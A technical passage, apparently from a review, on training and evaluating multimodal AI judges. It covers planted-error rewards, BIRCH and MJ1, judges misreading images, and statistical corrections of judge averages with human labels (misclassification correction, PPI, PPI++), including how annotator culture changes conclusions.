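A judge can reject the third version from its text alone, but it has to count the objects to reject the second. The judge should rank the three in the order shown. Its reward is 1 for the correct order, 2/3 if one of the three pairs is in the wrong order, 1/3 if two are, and 0 if it reverses the list. With a simpler pairwise reward, the judge sees two neighbouring versions and gets 1 if it prefers the better one and 0 otherwise.

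A judge that ignores the image can still score fairly high under both rewards. It can put the version with bad reasoning last and guess between the other two, which gives an average of 5/6 on the ranking reward and 3/4 on the pairwise one. But the training algorithm compares several verdicts on the same question, so it can still reward the judge for getting the visual comparison right.

Park and colleagues compared the rewards by training Flex-Judge-VL-7B on 10,000 examples in each of three ways. The table gives results on the 2024 benchmark, with the correlations averaged over its 14 categories:

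| Training | Correlation with human scores | Correct pairs, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 62.3% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.33 | 64.1% |
| Planted errors, pairwise reward | 0.33 | 64.4% |
| Planted errors, ranking reward | 0.36 | 64.8% |

Most of the gain on pairs came from ordinary preference data. The planted errors added little until Park and colleagues also used the ranking reward, which mainly improved single scores. However, the image added less than three points on this benchmark in Zou and colleagues' test, so the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting better use of the image. The improvement from 76.6% to 85.7% on visual errors is more relevant, although those errors are the same kind as those in the training data.

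Park and colleagues also report that their judges match GPT-4o at single scoring, with overall correlations of 0.466 and 0.457 against GPT-4o's 0.439. However, only GPT-4o's figure is a plain average over the 14 categories. Averaged the same way, the correlations for their two main judges are only 0.35 and 0.38.

In one of their examples, a candidate counted nine green particles in one flask and seven in another and concluded that the first solution was more concentrated. A judge without the training repeated both counts and gave the answer a 5. A trained judge counted nine and ten and rejected the answer, which a person had scored 1.

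### Cost, training and transfer

| Method | Calls for each comparison | Training | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRCH | 2 | None | Any judge, including closed models |
| MJ1's prompt | 1, with long output | None | Any judge |
| MJ1 | 1, with long output | About 70,000 examples | Open models |
| Planted errors | 1 | 3,000 examples in the main version | Open models |

BIRCH adds one call to the usual one, and that call produces both the corrections and the merged text. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B as judge, this raised the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. MJ1 needs no second call, but it writes a description and checks every time, which adds output tokens. More reasoning did not reliably help the judges in FOCUS, so longer output is not an advantage in itself.

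MJ1 has the best evidence of transfer to a new task. Its training data had no responses that mix text and generated images, yet its accuracy in judging them rose from 57.3% to 73.5%. This 16-point gain is close to the gains of 19 to 20 points on the tasks it was trained on. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were still slightly better on these mixed responses.

Judges trained on planted errors learned only from rankings, but the scores they gave single answers also moved closer to people's. The improvement did not extend reliably to charts, which made up about 7% of the training examples. On pairs of chart answers, excluding ties, both judges stayed close to chance. The 7-billion-parameter judge fell from 56.4% to 54.6%, and a second judge, built on Qwen3-VL-4B, rose from 51.3% to 53.2%.

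BIRCH needs no training data, so it doesn't depend on training that transfers to new cases, but Zou and colleagues tested it only on text answers about images and on models no newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. BIRCH and MJ1's prompt are the practical options for a developer who uses a closed model. Both are easy to try on a few hundred labelled pairs, which should include many where the longer or fuller answer is wrong.

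### When the judge misreads the image

Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 20 and the judge reads it as 30. With BIRCH, the judge will change a correct answer of 20 to 30, and with MJ1, it will write 30 in its description and reject the true claim. BIRCH's extra step can make the error harder to undo, because its final prompt describes the judge's own text as "a reliable and accurate reference answer".

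In an example from Zou and colleagues, one answer gave the correct value, 5,200 million, and the other gave 5.2 million. The judge copied the wrong figure into the anchor instead of correcting it. Even an accurate anchor is not always enough, because in another case the anchor was correct and the judge still preferred the fuller answer.

A judge may also report details that aren't in the image because an answer mentions them. In an example from Park and colleagues, a candidate reported 8.2 hospital beds per 1,000 people in Russia, and the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B "confirmed" the number on an infographic. The trained version found no figure for Russia on the infographic. BIRCH is vulnerable to this error because it starts from the candidates' text. MJ1 describes the images first, but its prompt already contains the responses. A developer could have the judge describe the image in a separate call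 without the answers, but the description might then omit the disputed detail, as captions did in Zou and colleagues' test.

Park and colleagues' error counts give a rough upper limit on the accuracy a judge could reach by making better use of its own perception. Flex-Judge-VL-7B misjudged 23.5% of pairs. On 9.4% of all pairs, it both misjudged the pair and failed to answer the question directly. If it had judged correctly whenever it could answer the question directly, and nothing else had changed, its accuracy would have been about 91%. The limit is rough because a wrong direct answer can also come from bad reasoning.

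Newer models still misread fine details. *VisionQ* (2026) tests 21 judges on close comparisons between the outputs of computer vision methods, such as which of several image crops is best on a given criterion. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for guessing. When the crops were shown in different orders, it picked the same one every time on only 64.7% of the questions. On 47 questions where two human raters agreed with the answer key, the best judge's answer differed from the key about one time in five.

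### Zooming, text readers and second models

A judge could zoom in on details that are too small for it to read. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-Thinker*, trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to crop and enlarge parts of an image, retrieve pages from long documents, and run simple checks on text. In one case, two answers gave different zip codes for mailing a complaint form. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model ARM-Thinker is built on, chose a Las Vegas code. ARM-Thinker searched the document, found the Carson City mailing address on page 5, and chose the correct code.

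ARM-Thinker improved on its base model by an average of 16.2% on reward-model benchmarks, a figure that combines the effects of the tools and the training. The first stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for calling a tool, whether or not the result was useful. *FaithEyes* (2026) attributes models' habit of calling visual tools and then ignoring the results to rewards of this kind. It proposes having the model assess whether each crop helped and including the share of helpful calls in the reward.

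Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, measured how much zooming helps six open models that answer questions about images. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 21.3, depending on the model and the benchmark, and zooming used many more tokens. They then replaced every crop that a model requested with a random crop from the same image. Results for two of the models, in percent:

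| Model and benchmark | No zooming | Zooming | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme, HR-Bench-8K | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, V* | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |

Thyme did just as well with random crops, so its gain did not come from seeing the right part of the image. Qwen3-VL-8B did depend on its crops, and its accuracy dropped when they were random. Part of the drop came because the model kept requesting new crops until it reached the limit without answering, but accuracy stayed well below normal when Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer. These models were answering questions rather than judging, but a developer can run the same test on a judge that zooms. If random crops leave the judge's accuracy unchanged, the zoom tool adds computation without helping the judge check the image.

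Zooming helps with small details but still leaves the judge to interpret the image. A separate program could do some of that work. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) includes two systems in which a text-reading program extracts the words and numbers from an image and a text-only model uses them to check a statement. Such a program can catch a misread number but may not record which bar the number belongs to. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents* describes Argos, a system that checks more than text. For each response, Argos selects from a set of scoring functions to check the final answer, the locations of the objects mentioned and the quality of the reasoning. Argos is designed to provide rewards for training other models, and the paper reports gains in those models' performance, which are only indirect evidence that the checks are accurate.

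A second reader is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the judge. Suppose each misreads 10 of 100 values. If their errors are independent, both will misread only about one value, so comparing their readings would expose about nine of the judge's ten errors. The developer could send the roughly 18 values on which they disagree to a person. If the second reader repeats six of the judge's errors, the comparison exposes only four. A developer can estimate how many errors the two share by having people read a sample of the values on which they agree.

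## Can a small set of human labels correct an average taken from a judge?

A small random sample of human labels can remove the bias from a judge's average, but the corrected figure is only slightly more precise than the labels alone unless the judge is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an example below, based on the average judge in JUPE, 1,000 verdicts add about as much precision as eight extra human labels. A change of task or answer style can make the correction wrong, and labels from one group may not represent another.

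### Why judging more answers does not help

Researchers often report averages of a judge's verdicts as direct measurements. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026), every metric is the average of yes-or-no verdicts by Claude Opus 4.7. Judging also takes so little compute that it can be done on a large scale. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), judging 13,300 generated images with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took less than one hour of H100 time.

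Collecting more verdicts from a judge reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions about images correctly and attaches its reasoning to each answer. At the average rates Cai and colleagues found for such answers, a judge accepts 88.3% of the right answers and 71.4% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts about 5,298 right ones and 2,856 wrong ones, so the model appears 81.5% accurate. The usual 95% interval is narrow, from 80.8% to 82.3%, but all of it is more than 20 points too high.

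The average can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge typically overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. With the rates above, the two kinds of error cancel only if the model is right 86% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would appear to be 86.6% accurate. Measured differences between models also shrink, so two models with true accuracies of 50% and 70% would appear to be 79.9% and 83.2% accurate.

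### Working back from the judge's error rates

If a developer knows how often the judge rejects wrong answers (CRR) and right answers (IRR), they can work back from the acceptance rate to the true accuracy. The judge accepts a share 1 − IRR of the right answers and 1 − CRR of the wrong ones, so:

acceptance rate = accuracy × (1 − IRR) + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − CRR)

Collecting the terms that contain the accuracy gives:

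acceptance rate = (1 − CRR) + accuracy × (CRR − IRR)

Solving for the accuracy gives the misclassification correction:

accuracy = (acceptance rate − (1 − CRR)) / (CRR − IRR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here it is with JUPE's average rates, for a model that is right 60% of the time:

| | No explanation | Reasoning attached |
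|---|---|---|
| CRR | 42.4% | 28.6% |
| IRR | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| Acceptance rate | 69.1% | 81.5% |
| Correction | (0.6906 − 0.576) / 0.191 | (0.8154 − 0.714) / 0.169 |
| Corrected accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The correction works only if CRR and IRR are measured on the same kind of answers it is applied to. If the developer measured them on bare answers and applied them to answers with reasoning, the result would be (0.8154 − 0.576) / 0.191, or 125%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the developer would know something was wrong. But the same mistake would make a model that is right only 20% of the time appear to be 90% accurate, and that figure would not look suspicious.

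Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' text answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and estimated its error rates from a random 10% of the human votes. The correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

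### The cost in sampling error

Dividing by 0.169 multiplies any random error in the acceptance rate by 5.9. With 1,000 judged answers, the margin of error on the acceptance rate is ±2.4 points, which becomes ±14 points after the correction. That assumes the developer knows CRR and IRR exactly. Usually they have to estimate both from labels, which adds two more terms:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × CRR(1 − CRR)/m₀ + θ² × IRR(1 − IRR)/m₁ ] / (CRR − IRR)²

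Here p is the acceptance rate among n judged answers, θ is the accuracy, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers people have labelled. With 80 wrong and 120 right answers labelled, the margin grows to about ±34 points. If those 200 answers are a random sample, the developer could ignore the judge and estimate accuracy from the labels alone, with a margin of only ±6.8 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than counting the human labels alone. A judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must classify about 85% of each correctly, even with an unlimited number of verdicts. On JUPE's main set of questions, every judge rejected fewer than 70% of the wrong answers, with or without a plausible explanation. None of seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough either, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini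 was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the division. It measures how far the judge is from people on a random labelled sample, and adds the average difference to the judge's average on the remaining outputs:

corrected average = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's verdict)

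Suppose people label 200 answers and find 120 right and 80 wrong. The judge accepts 106 of the right answers and 57 of the wrong ones, or 81.5% of the sample, which is 21.5 points higher than the 60% that people marked right. If the judge accepts 82% of another 1,000 answers, subtracting 21.5 points gives a corrected accuracy of 60.5%.

The variance has one part for the n judged answers and one for the m labelled answers:

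variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of human label − judge's verdict)/m

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no verdicts PPI is more precise than the misclassification correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. But PPI can still be less precise than counting the labels, because a judge that often disagrees with people makes the second part large. A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

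corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other outputs − judge's average on the labelled sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. In the example it is about 0.23, so the corrected accuracy is 60 + 0.23 × (82 − 81.5) = 60.1%. With the same 200 labels and 1,000 verdicts, the methods compare as follows:

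| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the human labels | 60.0% | ±6.8 points |
| Misclassification correction | 62.9% | ±34 points |
| PPI | 60.5% | ±8.1 points |
| PPI++ | 60.1% | ±6.7 points |

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) describes a method for estimating win rates that is closely related to PPI++. The judge compares every pair, and people label a random subset. PPI also works for scores. If a judge's scores average 3.9 out of 5 and people score a random sample 0.4 points lower on average than the judge does, the corrected average is 3.5. The correction doesn't make individual scores any less uncertain. Kumar and colleagues found intervals of about three points for these scores on most tasks.

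Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the votes as labels. The judges' raw averages were sometimes so biased that their 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. PPI++ removed this bias, and its intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. They were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the misclassification correction. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so the judges appear to have added no precision.

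These tests used text, and published applications of either method to multimodal judges are hard to find. Neither formula depends on the type of input, so both should work with images too. But the gain in precision may be small, because many multimodal judges are poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### How many labels are enough?

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses a judge's value as the number of human labels that would give the same precision without it:

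effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / total outputs))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the average judge in JUPE, on answers with reasoning, ρ² is only about 0.05, so combining 200 labels with 1,000 verdicts gives an estimate about as precise as 208 labels alone would. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge in JUPE that best separated right answers from wrong ones, has a ρ² of about 0.27 by the same calculation. Using its verdicts raises the equivalent number of labels to about 259.

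The formula also gives the number of labels needed for a chosen margin. For a model that is right 60% of the time, and with far more judged outputs than labels, a margin of ±5 points takes roughly:

| Judge | ρ² | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 0 | 370 |
| Average judge in JUPE | 0.05 | 350 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in JUPE | 0.27 | 270 |
| A better judge | 0.40 | 220 |
| A much better judge | 0.60 | 150 |

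Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and thinks a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. He also recommends at least 30 labels for each system being compared, with 15 as the absolute minimum. These numbers are enough for the method to work properly, but with 30 labels and a ρ² of 0.4, the margin in the example would still be about ±14 points.

The judge's average needs correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good systems and counted how often a standard test on the judge's raw scores found a difference. For scores from 1 to 5, these false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a level researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so even a small bias in favour of one system looks statistically significant.

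Arawjo constructed an example in which a developer changes an AI interview coach so that it writes more plainly. A judge then gives each response in 60 pairs a score out of 25. The change improves the responses by 1.5 points, but it also makes them shorter, and the judge favours longer responses. The judge's scores therefore show almost no difference (−0.08 points), even though its agreement with people is 0.83. With 15 human labels for each version, PPI++ estimates an improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The developer does not need to know that the judge favours longer responses, because the human labels capture the effect of any bias.

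The correction works only if the developer chooses the labelled outputs at random. Labelling only the cases that look doubtful would make the judge seem worse than it is. To compare two models on the same questions, the developer should have people label both models' answers to each sampled question. The developer also needs separate examples for improving the judge's prompt, because a judge whose prompt was adjusted to the labelled sample will make fewer errors on that sample than on other outputs.

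The source of the labels matters too. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* checked its judge against frontier models on 1,000 new images, and measured the judge's leniency as the difference between the judge's pass rate and GPT-6 Sol's. Correcting the judge's average with GPT-6 Sol's labels would give an estimate of GPT-6 Sol's average, including any bias GPT-6 Sol has.

### Which changes call for new labels?

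PPI assumes that the average difference between the judge and people is the same in the labelled sample as in the other outputs. The misclassification correction assumes only that CRR and IRR are the same in both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that the misclassification correction therefore remains valid when the share of right answers differs between the two sets, but PPI does not.

Suppose a developer tests the judge on a model that is right 60% of the time and finds that the judge overestimates its accuracy by 21.5 points. They then use this figure for a better model, which is right 80% of the time. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it accepts 84.9% of the new model's answers, and PPI gives 84.9 − 21.5 = 63.4%, almost 17 points too low. The misclassification correction gives the correct 80%.

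In practice, the error rates often change as well. In JUPE, the judges' average CRR and IRR without explanations were 43.8% and 25.0% on charts, but 36.5% and 24.8% on medical images. A developer who applied the chart rates to medical answers would estimate 76% accuracy for a model that is right 60% of the time. The samples are small, but the example shows how much a seven-point difference in CRR can change the estimate.

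Error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), people checked 100 verdicts by GPT-5.4-mini on whether an answer was based on an image, its caption or neither. Some older models gave very brief answers that were loosely related to the topic. The judge tended to count these as based on the image or the caption, while people tended not to.

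*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such differences can reverse a comparison. On text-only biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as judge and one set of error rates for both models, the misclassification correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much better at telling Qwen's right and wrong answers apart than Gemma's (CRR − IRR was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma). PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 or 15 points.

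Fiedler recommends checking whether CRR − IRR is the same for both models before sharing error rates between them, but warns that this check is not sufficient. JUPE shows why. Reasoning lowered both rates by similar amounts, so the difference between them hardly changed, from 0.191 to 0.169. Two models that are each right 60% of the time would pass the check, but if the no-explanation rates were used for both, the one that attaches its reasoning would appear 65 points more accurate. A developer should therefore compare the two models' CRRs and IRRs separately.

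Some changes need only new verdicts, because the human labels are still correct:

| What changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| The judge's version or instructions | New verdicts on the labelled outputs |
| The explanation, but not the answer | New verdicts on the labelled outputs, if the labels concern only the answer |
| The model that writes the answers | New labels for PPI, and enough new labels to check CRR and IRR for the misclassification correction |
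| The task or the kind of image | New labels |
| The people whose opinion matters | New labels from those people |

A provider may update a model without changing its name, so periodically rerunning the judge on the labelled outputs is an easy precaution.

### Whose labels count?

A statistical correction moves the judge's average towards the opinions of the people who supplied the labels. Who those people are should make little difference when the task is to read the height of a bar in a chart, but it matters much more when the judge assesses whether a picture looks appropriate or appealing.

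*Jury Duty* tested this with 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half of them American in style and half mainland Chinese. Each image came with a question that people in the two countries might answer differently. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as a source of fresh, reliable meals. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

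Raters within each group largely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12, and their average ratings of the same image differed by 1.77 points. Both groups recognised which culture the images came from, so they disagreed about how to rate the images rather than about what the images showed.

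Six judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-Flash, rated the same images. On the American images, their average error was 0.87 points against the American annotators and 1.10 against the Chinese ones. On the Chinese images, it was 1.83 points against the Americans and 0.94 against the Chinese. The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so they were usually closer to whichever group was more generous, and on these images that was mostly the Chinese group. Their lower error against the Chinese annotators therefore need not mean that they share Chinese tastes.

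The choice of labels could reverse a conclusion. On average, the judges rated the American images 0.16 points higher than the Chinese ones. The American annotators rated them 2.20 points higher, and the Chinese annotators rated them 0.85 points lower. PPI would turn the judges' small difference into a large advantage for the American images if it used the American annotators' labels, and into a disadvantage if it used the Chinese annotators' labels. Mixing the labels equally would give an advantage of about 0.7 points, which matches neither group's ratings.

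Changing the judges' instructions did not solve the problem. Telling the judges to answer as an American moved their ratings in the right direction, but five of the six still rated Chinese images more like the Chinese annotators than the American ones. Showing them five rated examples slightly increased their error against the American annotators on Chinese images, even when the examples came from Americans.

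The gap between the groups is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the questions to divide the groups. Each group had only five annotators, all familiar with both cultures, so the results can't represent either country as a whole. A smaller test with 30 pairs of real photographs found the same pattern, but with smaller differences.

*Jury Duty* recommends reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. The same applies to corrected averages, so each group needs its own set of labels. On these images, the judges would barely reduce the number of labels needed. The highest agreement between any judge and either group was a weighted kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Arawjo considers a judge below 0.41 not worth using, so a developer with questions like these would do about as well with the human labels alone.
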